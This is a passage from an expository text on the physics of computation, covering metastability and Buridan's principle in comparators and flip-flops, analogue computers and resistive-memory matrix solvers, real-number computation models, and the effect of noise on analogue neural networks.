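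The condition also depends on how finely we describe the physical states. Suppose an ordinary NAND gate outputs 3.41 V when both inputs are low and 3.39 V when only one is. Both voltages count as 1, but a precise enough meter would show whether one or both inputs were low. If 3.41 V and 3.39 V are different physical states, interpreting the gate as NAND fails the condition too, and few real gates would meet it. One remedy is to count only differences that affect what later components do. The next TTL gate gives the same digit for 3.41 V as for 3.39 V, but another of Shagrir's gates may give a low output for 1 V and a middle output for 4 V.

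## A comparator near its threshold: from a continuous input to a yes or no

Logic gates are reliable as long as their inputs stay out of the forbidden zone between 0 and 1. But a voltage from outside the circuit, for example from a temperature sensor, can have any value, so some component has to turn it into a digit. The simplest such component is a comparator, which should output 1 when its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 2.5 V, it should realise the step function

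f(x) = 1 if x > 2.5 V, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

Measurement error makes this function hard to test near the threshold. If a meter accurate to 0.01 V reads 2.495 V, the input may be on either side of the threshold, so either output may be correct. An engineer could therefore accept either answer for inputs within 0.01 V of the threshold. But the comparator may also fail to give any answer by the time the next component needs one, and accepting either answer doesn't prevent this.

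### Buridan's principle

In the story of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport generalised the story, claiming that a device cannot make a discrete decision within a bounded length of time about an input that has a continuous range of values.

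For any deadline t, we write A_t(x) for the comparator's output voltage at time t when the input is x. As in TTL, outputs of at most 0.4 V count as 0 and outputs of at least 2.4 V count as 1.

1. A_t(x) depends continuously on x, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output at time t.
2. By time t, an input of 2 V has led to a 0 and an input of 3 V has led to a 1. Otherwise the device has already missed the deadline.
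3. As x rises from 2 V to 3 V, A_t(x) goes from at most 0.4 V to at least 2.4 V without jumping. Some input must therefore give exactly 1.4 V at time t, which is neither digit.
4. By continuity, inputs very close to that one give voltages close to 1.4 V, so a whole interval of inputs leads to neither digit.

A later deadline narrows this interval but never removes it. Therefore, no device that obeys continuous laws can realise the step function within a fixed time over an unbroken range of voltages around the threshold. Accepting either answer near the threshold doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

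### How a flip-flop gets stuck

Many comparators store their answer in a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one binary digit. Its core is a loop of two inverters, each of which receives the other's output. The loop has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. In each state, one output is high and the other is low, and each keeps the other in place. The loop also has a balance point, where both voltages are about halfway between high and low. Engineers call a flip-flop near this point metastable. In *Metastability and Synchronizers*, Ginosar (2011) compares a metastable flip-flop to a golf ball that has stopped on top of a ridge. The slightest wind will make the ball roll down, but nobody can predict which side it will roll down.

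Near the balance point, the inverters amplify the difference between their two voltages. An initial difference d grows to d·e^(t/τ) after time t, where the time constant τ is the time the difference takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. Suppose τ is 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the comparator starts the loop with a difference equal to x − 2.5 V. If the input is 1 millivolt above the threshold, the difference takes 0.14 nanoseconds to reach 1 V. If the input is 1 microvolt above it, the difference takes 0.28 nanoseconds, and each further thousandfold reduction in the starting difference adds 0.14 nanoseconds. If the difference is exactly zero, it never grows. By contrast, as Kinniment (2009) points out, hardware that compares whole numbers always finishes within a fixed time.

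Engineers resisted this conclusion for years because, as Lamport recalls in a note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, written in 1976), they thought continuity didn't apply to a flip-flop, whose stable states are discrete. In the paper, he and Palais agree that the final state jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses the threshold, but the argument is about the state at a finite time, which need not jump.

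They show this by treating the output over all time as a single object. Two outputs count as close if they stay close together over a long enough period. Suppose a device signals "yes" with a positive pulse and "no" with a negative one of the same size. As the input approaches the threshold from above, the positive pulse comes later and later. By this standard, a pulse that comes after a thousand years is very close to no pulse, and so is an equally late negative pulse. The output can therefore change continuously from "yes" to "no" by passing through an input that produces no pulse. If every pulse had to arrive within a microsecond, the output could not change continuously from one to the other.

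The proof still depends on the device itself behaving continuously. Lamport and Palais note that this follows from fairly natural assumptions when ordinary differential equations describe the device. They knew of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space as well as time.

### Laboratory evidence

Chaney and Molnar (1973), in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits*, photographed oscilloscope traces of metastable flip-flops. They changed two inputs at almost the same moment to give the circuit an unclear signal. The outputs of one type of flip-flop hovered between 0 and 1 for varying lengths of time. In another type, built from TTL NAND gates, both outputs swung up and down together several times before settling in opposite states.

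Their laboratory, the Computer Systems Laboratory at Washington University, also measured how long the delays last. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974) reports that, after the first 21 nanoseconds, the chance that a TTL flip-flop was still unsettled fell by a factor of e about every 1.8 nanoseconds. According to this fit, about one in ten million of the flip-flops that entered the undecided region would still be there after 50 nanoseconds. Some Schottky-clamped flip-flops, a faster type, stayed undecided for seconds. The report also names commercial computers, including the PDP-10, in which the problem had apparently caused significant failures.

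The exponential decline fits the theory well, but no measurement can show that the delay has no upper limit. Lamport accepts this and compares his principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Any finite set of measurements of an orbit also fits infinitely many other curves, just as the adder's readings fitted a sum with a ripple. In practice, the principle means that a decision may occasionally take much longer than usual.

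In modern chips, the halfway voltage seldom reaches the output. Ginosar explains that after passing through a few more inverters, it will almost certainly look like a 0 or a 1. However, this digit may change later than the timing of the rest of the circuit allows.

### How long to wait

Computer engineers call a device that makes such decisions an arbiter, and they call Buridan's principle the arbiter problem. It arises whenever a computer receives signals from something that does not share its clock. For example, a disk drive may set a flag to request attention just as the computer checks the flag. It hardly matters whether the computer responds now or one instruction later. But if the flag's voltage is halfway between 0 and 1, some circuits may read it as 0 and others as 1, and the computer may behave unpredictably. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)*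 (2026) still describes metastability as unavoidable when signals pass between parts of a chip with different clocks.

The usual remedy is to give the flip-flop time to settle before anything uses its output. The mean time between failures is then

MTBF = e^(t/τ) / (T_w f_c f_d).

Here t is the time allowed for settling and τ is the flip-flop's time constant. T_w is the length of the short window around each clock tick in which an input change can make the flip-flop metastable. f_c is the clock frequency, and f_d is the number of input changes per second.

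A change at a random moment falls within the window with probability T_w f_c, so the flip-flop becomes metastable T_w f_c f_d times per second on average. The probability that it is still metastable after time t is e^(−t/τ). Multiplying that rate by this probability gives the failure rate, and the formula is its reciprocal.

Suppose τ and T_w are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 GHz and the input changes 100 million times per second. The flip-flop then becomes metastable two million times per second. The table shows how quickly waiting helps.

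| Time allowed for settling | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.25 ns | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.5 ns | 10 hours |
| 0.75 ns | 306 years |
| 1 ns | 82 million years |

These figures are very sensitive to τ. If τ doubled to 40 picoseconds, a wait of 1 nanosecond would again give a mean time between failures of only ten hours. Ginosar warns that a low supply voltage or an extreme temperature can increase τ by several orders of magnitude. Failures also become more frequent as the number of flip-flops grows. A chip with a thousand of them, each averaging 82 million years between failures, would fail about once every 82,000 years.

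### Which function the comparator realises

One solution is to exclude inputs near the threshold. If only voltages up to 2.49 V or from 2.51 V upwards are admissible, the comparator realises the step function on that range within a fixed time. In the example with τ = 20 picoseconds, even the admissible inputs closest to the threshold produce a difference of 1 V in about 0.09 nanoseconds. Computers do much the same internally, using clocks to ensure that no circuit reads a register while its voltages are changing.

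Nobody can guarantee that a sensor's output will stay out of the excluded band, though, and a circuit that checked for this would need thresholds of its own. The laboratory's 1974 report reprints a 1966 memo that illustrates this regress with a story. A woman with two doors always answers the doorbell that rings first. When the postman and the milkman ring almost together, she cannot tell which was first, so she decides to toss a coin whenever she is in doubt. But then she may be unable to decide whether she is in doubt. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen, 2016) cites Leonard Marino's general result from 1981 that no non-trivial digital circuit can be guaranteed to avoid, resolve or detect metastability.

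Another option is to drop the deadline. The Washington laboratory described an arbiter that detects when its flip-flop has settled, while the machines that depend on it wait. The average delay is short, but most computers run on clocks that do not stop for a late output. A comparator of this kind can realise the step function for every voltage except the exact balance point, where it may never settle. It then realises a partial function, which has no value for some inputs.

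Mendler and Stroup, in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct*, show why unlimited time doesn't remove this gap. They consider an arbiter that decides which of two processors may use a shared connection. It should eventually grant one of the two requests if both persist, keep the grant in force while that request lasts, and never grant both at once. They prove that, under their assumptions about timing and resetting, no continuous device can always meet all three requirements.

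The same reasoning applies to the comparator. If an input eventually produces a definite 0, so do all inputs close enough to it, and the same is true of 1. Two such sets of inputs can't cover a continuous range of voltages without overlapping, because a point on the border between them would belong to neither. Some input must therefore produce either no definite output or both outputs. Computable analysis has a parallel theorem, that every computable function of real numbers is continuous. Mendler and Stroup think it plausible that a widely copied arbiter fails to produce an output only for inputs that have zero probability, but they have no proof.

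Most engineers keep the deadline and accept a small chance of failure. With a wait of 1 nanosecond, the flip-flop in the example misses the deadline for about four in 10²⁴ input changes. A comparator with this failure rate realises the step function over the whole range of voltages with very high probability, provided that either digit is acceptable very near the threshold. That probability depends on how the inputs are distributed. Lamport notes that a test circuit designed to search for the balance point can delay an arbiter for milliseconds, even if the arbiter normally decides within a microsecond. A claim that accepts occasional failures must therefore state how often each input is likely to occur, as well as the admissible range.

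### Letting noise decide

Real circuits always have some noise. Ginosar puts thermal noise at between a microvolt and a millivolt, far more than the voltage differences that cause the longest delays. It seems that noise should push any flip-flop off its balance point, as vibrations make a ball fall from a knife edge.

Lamport replies that noise can also push a flip-flop towards the balance point. Noise prevents anyone from holding the circuit there on purpose, but the circuit can still get there by accident. If we treat noise as a second, unpredictable input, the device's behaviour still depends continuously on both inputs together, so some combinations lead to no answer by the deadline.

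Noise changes the function. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, an input exactly at the threshold produces a 1 in half the trials. An input 1 millivolt above the threshold does so in 84% of trials, and one 3 millivolts above it in 99.9%. Apart from rare late outputs, the comparator realises a smooth function from voltages to probabilities. This function is defined for every input, including the threshold, but testing it requires many trials at each voltage.

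### Passing on an undecided digit

Friedrichs and colleagues propose letting an undecided, or metastable, digit through and designing the circuit so that it affects only part of the result. This is possible because a NAND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 1 even if its other input is metastable.

The code a converter uses for numbers affects how large an error an unresolved comparison can cause. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so an input near the boundary between them may leave all three digits unresolved, and the output could be any number from 0 to 7. In Gray code, where neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit, 3 is 010 and 4 is 110. With a suitable circuit, only the first digit is then unresolved, so the output can only be 3 or 4.

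Such a circuit realises a function in which each digit can be 0, 1 or undecided. Ideally, an output digit is definite whenever it would be the same for every combination of 0s and 1s in place of the undecided inputs. Unlike the middle band of Shagrir's gate, an undecided digit may turn into a 0 or a 1 at any moment, and later components cannot reliably recognise it.

*Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) proves that no program can work out this ideal function for every Turing machine. For machines that finish in polynomial time, a program can handle a small number of undecided digits efficiently. With arbitrarily many, the problem is co-NP-complete, so it probably has no fast general method.

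### Quantum measurements and human decisions

Some quantum measurements have only discrete results, which might seem to contradict Buridan's principle. Measuring an electron's spin in a given direction yields either "up" or "down". Lamport imagines an arbiter in which the signal controls a magnet that sets an electron's spin. A second magnet then deflects the electron towards one of two detectors. If the signal is changing at that moment, nobody can predict the spin, but it seems that the electron must still hit one detector or the other.

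Lamport replies that the electron has to start from a limited region if the result is to come by a deadline. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then gives it some chance of moving so fast that the second magnet barely deflects it and it passes between the detectors. A real apparatus of this kind produces a continuous spread of positions with two peaks. In the version published in a physics journal, *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (2012) adds that a later analysis of the apparatus supports his conclusion. He admits that he has no general argument for quantum systems, so his case is weaker there than in classical physics, where the principle follows from continuity.

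He also applies the principle to people. A driver who reaches a railway crossing early enough crosses before the train, and one who arrives late enough waits. If the car's position depends continuously on its arrival time, some arrival times leave it on the track when the train comes. A driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road is safer, because he can stop and then has no deadline for deciding.

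If this is right, nobody can be certain of deciding in time, so someone who fails to act because of indecision may have an excuse that someone who does the wrong thing lacks. One could reply that the failure to act was still wrong, even if the person was not to blame. The excuse is also hard to establish in any particular case, because the argument shows only that some circumstances lead to fatal hesitation, not how common they are. The argument also assumes that human behaviour depends continuously on circumstances, which is harder to verify for a brain than for a flip-flop. Lamport says it is an open question whether the principle accounts for any real accidents.

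## Analogue computers and networks with real-valued weights

An analogue computer represents numbers directly as voltages or the angles of rotating shafts. While it calculates, it doesn't convert continuous voltages into digits as a comparator does. Its components include adders and integrators. An integrator outputs the running total of its input over time. Engineers could use integrators to solve differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change, well before digital computers were common.

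### Solving an equation with integrators

In a mechanical analogue computer called a differential analyser, an integrator is a turntable with the rim of a small wheel resting on it. The *Operating Manual for Synchro Operated Differential Analyser* describes one in which electric drives turn the table and shift it sideways, which changes the wheel's distance from the centre. If the table turns through a small angle dx while the wheel is at distance y from the centre, a length y dx of the surface passes under the wheel, so a wheel of radius r turns through the angle y dx/r. As the table keeps turning, these small turns add up to (1/r)∫y dx.

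In suitable units, the equation y″ = −y describes a weight on a spring. Here y is the weight's displacement, y′ its velocity and y″ its acceleration, which points back towards the weight's rest position. To solve the equation, an operator connects three parts in a loop.

1. The first integrator receives the acceleration y″ and produces the velocity y′.
2. The second integrator receives y′ and produces the displacement y.
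3. A sign changer turns y into −y and sends it back to the first integrator, because the equation makes −y equal to y″.

The machine can use y to compute y because an integrator's output depends on its starting value and the input it has already received. Suppose the operator starts with y = 0 and y′ = 1. The velocity makes y rise, a positive y makes the velocity fall, and y eventually turns back. The machine traces out y = sin t and y′ = cos t. Without the sign changer, it would solve y″ = y, and y would grow roughly like eᵗ until some part reached its limit.

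If both integrators run 0.1% too fast, the machine produces sin(1.001t), which can differ from sin t by as much as 0.001t. With a tolerance of 0.05, it realises the sine function up to about t = 50, or eight oscillations. The admissible range therefore needs a time limit, even though y always stays between −1 and 1.

The best-known early analogue computer, which Vannevar Bush built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was accurate to roughly one part in a thousand. *The Differential Analyzer* (Bush, 1931) describes a method of successive approximations for problems that needed greater accuracy. One way to use such a method is to have the machine calculate only the correction to a rough solution. If the rough solution is within 1%, an error of 0.1% in the correction is at most 0.001% of the answer. But according to *The California Institute of Technology Electric Analog Computer*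 (1949), the vast majority of engineering problems required accuracy no better than 1%.

### Shannon's model

Claude Shannon, in *Mathematical Theory of the Differential Analyzer* (1941), described an ideal version of these machines, the general purpose analog computer, built from exact constants, adders, multipliers and integrators. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that such machines generate exactly the solutions of equations of the form y′ = p(y), where y may be a list of quantities and p consists of polynomials. For the spring, the list has two entries, with y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁. Shannon's original argument had gaps, and mathematicians took several decades to state and prove the result correctly.

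Shannon's machine has no input except time, and it must show f(t) at exactly time t. This excludes some familiar functions, including the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Under a looser requirement, x is entered as a starting value and the output approaches f(x) over time. For example, a machine that obeys y′ = x − y² and starts at y = 1 settles towards √x for any positive x. By this standard, an analogue machine can compute the gamma function. Over a bounded range of inputs that includes its endpoints, it can compute the same real functions as a Turing machine.

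Clock time is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for an analogue computer, because making every integrator twice as fast halves the solving time without making the problem easier. Theorists therefore measure the length of the path that the machine's variables trace out. Ulmann and colleagues report that a function is computable in polynomial time by a Turing machine if and only if a polynomial differential equation computes it along a path of polynomial length.

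### Gaining precision on a modern chip

Some current work on analogue computing deals with matrix equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Resistive memory suits these equations because each cell has an adjustable conductance. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it, and the currents from a row of cells add up on a shared wire. Amplifiers in a feedback loop adjust the voltages until the currents match b. The final voltages represent x.

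Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, built such a solver from cells that each had only eight conductance levels, or three binary digits (bits). In one test with four unknowns, the feedback circuit by itself gave answers with an average relative error of 18.6%, or about 2.4 bits of precision. So they ran the circuit repeatedly, and after each run they used a more precise multiplication to find how far off the answer still was.

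For example, suppose the equation is 1.1x = 1, but the crude circuit can only store the coefficient as 1. Its first answer is x = 1. The precise multiplier computes 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, which is 0.1 too large, so the crude circuit gives a correction of −0.1. The new answer, 0.9, gives 0.99, which is 0.01 too small. The next answers are 0.91 and 0.909, and the exact solution is 0.90909… The error shrinks tenfold each time because the stored coefficient is close to the real one. If the real coefficient were 2.5 and the circuit still stored 1, each correction would overshoot so far that the error would grow.

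In the experiments, each cycle added about three bits of precision, and a system with four unknowns reached 24 bits after nine cycles. For a 16 by 16 table of coefficients, the relative errors were around one part in ten million after ten cycles.

The extra precision comes from the multiplier, which works with digits. The researchers split each 24-bit coefficient into three-bit slices and stored the slices in separate cells. Converters turned the cells' currents into digital numbers, which ordinary logic shifted and added, so each current only had to be close enough to the right level. In a test with 12-bit numbers, all 1,152 partial results were exactly right. The paper fairly describes the matrix operations as fully analogue, but the machine still depends on the kind of grouping and safety margins that protect signals between logic gates.

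The feedback circuit settled in about 120 nanoseconds. The paper's often-quoted thousandfold gain in throughput over digital processors is a best-case projection that assumes faster circuits. The company Anatrix has since put the approach on a single chip, the AX100. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip for one-step matrix* (2026) reports that the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds in the company's tests, but gives no figure for its accuracy.

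### Two theories of computing with real numbers

Turing machines work on finite strings of symbols, but most real numbers cannot be written as finite strings. Mathematicians have dealt with this in two incompatible ways.

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale proposed a machine that holds any real number, with all its digits, in one memory cell. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide or compare two such numbers exactly in a single step. In computable analysis, which came up earlier with the voltage adder, a machine receives only approximations. Papayannopoulos, in *Unrealistic Models for Realistic Computations*, describes a user who asks for f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ. The machine may request x to within 2⁻ᵐ, for any m and any number of times, but it must give its answer after finitely many steps.

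To square a number x between 0 and 8 in this way, the machine can use m = n + 5. An error of 2⁻ᵐ in x then changes x² by at most slightly more than 16 × 2⁻ᵐ, which is about half the permitted error, leaving the rest for rounding.

The two theories disagree about whether the comparator's step function is computable. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine computes it with a single comparison between x and 2.5. In computable analysis, no machine can compute it. Suppose x is exactly 2.5 and every approximation the machine receives is 2.5. The machine must stop when its approximations determine x only to within some 2⁻ᵐ. Numbers slightly above 2.5 fit the same approximations, so its output would have to be close to both 0 and 1. The same argument applies to any jump, which is why only continuous functions are computable in this sense.

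The square root is the opposite case, because it is computable in computable analysis but not on a Blum–Shub–Smale machine. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine has only arithmetic and comparisons, so all inputs that follow the same path through its program get their answer from the same ratio of two polynomials. Such a ratio can equal √x for only finitely many values of x. A program has only countably many paths, and there are uncountably many positive inputs, so no program computes √x for all of them. In computable analysis the square root is easy, because the machine only has to approximate √x to any requested accuracy.

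Computable analysis describes a measured device better because it relates the accuracy of the output to the accuracy of the input, as any claim about a tolerance must, and never requires knowing whether a voltage is exactly 2.5 volts. It is still an idealisation, because its machine can always obtain the input x more precisely, while every real meter has limited precision.

The Blum–Shub–Smale model is useful for counting the operations in an algorithm. Solving N linear equations by elimination takes about N³/3 multiplications, or some 45 million for 512 equations. A digital processor multiplies rounded numbers of a fixed length, so each multiplication takes about the same time and the count is a good guide to the running time. Papayannopoulos therefore recommends the model for comparing algorithms at a high level, and computable analysis for finer questions and for the general theory of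 what is computable. In his earlier thesis, *Computing, Modelling, and Scientific Practice* (2018, under the spelling Papagiannopoulos), he took the existence of both theories as a sign that mathematicians use the word "algorithm" in more than one way.

An operation count can also be misleading because it doesn't reflect how strongly errors in the data can affect the solution. The condition number of the coefficient matrix measures this sensitivity. Zuo and colleagues found that their crude circuit achieved four or five bits of precision when the condition number was 1.6 but only 2.4 bits when it was 7.7, although elimination needs the same number of exact steps in both cases.

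### A weight that contains the answers

A neural network is a collection of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up its inputs after multiplying them by fixed numbers, the weights. In the networks that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), each neuron then clips the total to the range from 0 to 1. If z is the total, the output is

σ(z) = 0 if z < 0, z if 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 1 if z > 1.

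The neurons feed back into one another, and all update together at each tick. If the weights are whole numbers, such a network is a finite automaton. If they are fractions, it can simulate any Turing machine. If they are arbitrary real numbers, it can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

The best-known problem of this kind is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm does this correctly for every program. But we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define an endless list of bits in which bit k is 1 if program k stops and 0 if it does not. A single real number can encode the whole list. We write the number in base 4, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0, and use it as a weight w.

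The clipped sum can read this weight one digit at a time. If the first digit is 3, then w is at least 3/4, so 4w − 2 is at least 1 and the neuron outputs 1. If the first digit is 1, then w is at most 1/2, so 4w − 2 is at most 0 and the neuron outputs 0. If b is this output, the network then calculates 4w − 2b − 1, which removes the first digit and moves the others up one place. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the weight is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375, and the network reads it as follows.

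| Number to read | 4 × number − 2 | Bit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.859375 | 1.4375 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the possible values, so the neuron can tell those values apart even though its response is continuous. To find out whether program 1,000 stops, the network reads 1,000 digits and reports the last one. The weight already contains the answers, so the rest of the network, which is ordinary, doesn't solve the halting problem.

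The same method works for any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, with one digit for each string. It is slow, because there are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that, in polynomial time, such a network can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with an advice string that has polynomial length and depends only on the length of the input. This class, called P/poly, still includes some problems that no Turing machine can solve unaided.

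The logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that these networks produce uncomputable results only because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them. He is right about the example, since nobody could calculate the weight in order to build it. Nature might supply such a weight without anyone calculating it, but nobody could then know which questions it could be used to answer, and no finite set of tests could show that its later digits were correct.

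The weight must also be very precise, because each reading multiplies any error in it by 4, much as errors grew at every stage in the chain of amplifiers. If the weight is off by one part in a million, the error after ten readings is as large as the number itself, and the eleventh bit is worthless. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the number of digits that matter grows at most in proportion to the running time. A run of 1,000 steps therefore needs only finitely many digits, but it may need thousands. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, which is about 60 binary digits.

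Ulmann and colleagues call the extra power an artefact of unlimited precision and noise-free constants. Blakey (2014), in *Ray tracing*, comes to a similar conclusion about ideal optical systems of lenses and mirrors, for which no Turing machine can always determine whether a ray of light reaches a given point. Some closely related constructions need lenses with irrational focal lengths, and even a very close rational approximation is not enough. Blakey distinguishes the precision needed to use a device from the precision needed to manufacture it. Manufacturing these lenses would require infinite precision, as would building a network with the halting weight.

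### What noise leaves of this power

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen examined the effect of noise under four main assumptions.

- The network has a fixed number of neurons and updates in separate steps.
- The neurons' values stay within a bounded range.
- Random noise of a fixed kind disturbs the values at every step and spreads them out fairly smoothly.
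- The network must classify every input string correctly with a probability that stays clear of one half, for example at least two thirds.

Under these assumptions, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, even if its weights are arbitrary real numbers.

The proof uses the probabilities of the network's possible states after it has read a string. If two strings produce nearly the same probabilities, the network must classify them alike whatever symbols are then added to both, because further steps cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart. In a bounded range with smoothing noise, only finitely many sets of probabilities can all differ noticeably from one another. The strings therefore fall into finitely many classes, and a finite automaton with one state for each class gives the same answers as the network.

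This also means that networks with fractional weights can no longer simulate every Turing machine, since they do so by storing an unlimited tape in the digits of a neuron's value. The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because a laptop has finite memory and so, strictly speaking, is also a finite automaton, though one with an enormous number of states.

Maass and Sontag proved a stronger limit in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distributions Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages* (1999). Gaussian noise has some chance of moving a network's values from any state to any region of their range. A network with such noise cannot do everything that a finite automaton can, because its answer can depend only on the last k symbols of the input, for some fixed k. For example, an automaton with a few states can remember whether a string began with a 1, however long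 the string is, but this network cannot.

To see why, suppose that at each step the noise has probability c of erasing the network's entire memory. After k steps, the earlier symbols can change the network's probability of accepting by at most (1 − c)ᵏ. If the network must be right two thirds of the time, this probability must differ by at least one third between strings it should accept and strings it should reject. If c is 2%, symbols from more than 55 steps ago can no longer make that difference. Von Neumann's memory with a flip rate of 1% decays at exactly this rate. The theorem holds however weak the noise is, but its practical importance depends on c. If c is one in a trillion, the network can retain a symbol for about a trillion steps.

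Ulmann and colleagues report that analogue machines keep exactly the power of a Turing machine if they must withstand arbitrarily small disturbances. This seems to conflict with these theorems, but the assumptions differ. Maass and Orponen fix both the noise and the range of values, whereas a machine can store an ever longer tape if its noise can be made smaller or its variables can grow without limit. A real device can't keep doing either for long. If neighbouring values are one volt apart, storing 20 decimal digits in a single voltage takes up to 10²⁰ volts.

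### The cost of reading more digits

A computer could try to obtain a number by measuring a physical quantity instead of having the number built into a network. Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker studied a Turing machine connected to an experiment. The experiment acts as an oracle, a black box that answers the machine's queries. In computable analysis, an oracle answers each query in one step, but an experiment takes time to run.

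One of their experiments fires particles at a wedge whose tip is at an unknown position between 0 and 1. A particle bounces one way if it strikes above the tip and the other way if it strikes below. The machine fires first at ½, then at ¾ if the tip is higher or ¼ if it is lower, and so on. Each shot halves the remaining interval and so gives another binary digit of the tip's position.

If the tip is perfectly sharp, every shot takes the same time, and reading n digits takes n shots. The combined machine can then solve the problems in P/poly in polynomial time, as the networks with real weights can. In *The Impact of Models of a Physical Oracle on Computational Power* (2012), Beggs, Costa and Tucker replaced the sharp tip with a smoothly rounded one. Near the middle of a rounded tip, the surface faces the cannon almost squarely, so the particle moves sideways slowly and takes a long time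 to reach a detector. They proved that, for any smooth shape, this time grows at least exponentially with the number of digits.

Suppose a shot that misses the middle of the tip by a fraction d of the whole range takes 1/d milliseconds. The nth shot misses by at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it takes at least 2ⁿ milliseconds. The tenth binary digit therefore takes at least about a second, the twentieth 17 minutes, the thirtieth 12 days and the fortieth 35 years.

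Beggs, Costa and Tucker argue that the resources needed for many measurements grow exponentially in this way. The comparator of the previous section is an exception only if its circuit has no noise. Its voltage difference grows exponentially, so without noise each further digit adds only the same short delay. Once the noise is larger than the difference, the experimenter has to average many trials. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many trials, so ten more binary digits take about a million times as many.

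Even if reading n digits of the tip's position takes time exponential in n, the machine is still more powerful than a Turing machine. In polynomial time, it can read a number of digits that grows like the logarithm of the time. If the position encoded the halting problem, the machine could determine whether program k halts, provided the input is padded to a length of 2ᵏ symbols. The exponential reading time makes the digits much less useful, but the argument still assumes that the position has infinitely many of them.

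Blakey proposes counting precision as a resource, alongside time and memory. Suppose a user sets an input with an error of up to ε₁ and reads the output with an error of up to ε₂. The pairs (ε₁, ε₂) for which the user still gets the right answer form a region in the plane, and Blakey defines the required precision as 1 divided by the region's area.

His simplest example stores n bits as the angle of a ray of light and reads them back. The circle has to hold 2ⁿ values, so each gets a sector of 2π/2ⁿ radians. If the ray points to the middle of its sector, the two errors together may be at most π/2ⁿ. The permitted pairs of errors then form a triangle with an area of ½(π/2ⁿ)², and the required precision is 2²ⁿ⁺¹/π². Each additional bit multiplies this by 4. The combined error may be at most about 0.18 degrees for ten bits and less than 0.0002 degrees for twenty.

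Measuring only time and memory greatly overstates the efficiency of some analogue devices because it ignores the precision they require. Blakey designed an analogue machine that factorises whole numbers in polynomial time and space, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do. To factorise N, it finds a point with whole-number coordinates on the curve xy = N. The required precision, however, grows exponentially with the number of digits in N. If an apparatus of this kind is a metre wide and has to fit coordinates up to N, neighbouring whole numbers are only about a micrometre apart when N has six digits, and about the width of an atom apart when it has ten or eleven.

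The link between precision and memory is quite general. Ulmann and colleagues mention a recent proof that the memory a Turing machine uses corresponds to the precision with which an analogue machine must maintain its variables. Storing more information in an analogue variable therefore requires controlling it more precisely.

### Do physical quantities have exact values?

The wedge and the halting weight both depend on a position or a conductance having infinitely many digits. The physicists Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo deny that physical quantities do. In papers such as Gisin's *Real Numbers Are the Hidden Variables of Classical Mechanics* (2020), they argue that a physical quantity can contain only a finite amount of information, whereas a typical real number contains an infinite amount. On their view, a particle's position has a certain number of definite digits at any moment, and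 there is no fact about what the rest are. The next few digits have propensities, or tendencies, to take particular values later, and the digits after those have no such tendencies.

This affects what can be predicted. In one simple system, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part. Each step moves the binary digits one place to the left, much as the network did with its weight. If only the first 50 binary digits are definite at the start, the initial state does not determine where the system will be after 50 steps. Gisin and Del Santo conclude that even classical physics, the standard example of a deterministic theory, is not deterministic if we don't assume that its quantities have infinitely many digits.

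Fraser and Miller (2025), in *From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back*, take the proposal seriously but find problems in it. Allowing only fractions would not help, because a fraction such as ½ still has a definite digit in every decimal place (0.5000…). But a string of digits that ends in propensities and blanks may not be a number in any ordinary sense. It is also unclear how the equations of motion should act on such a string, since they normally apply to a value as a whole.

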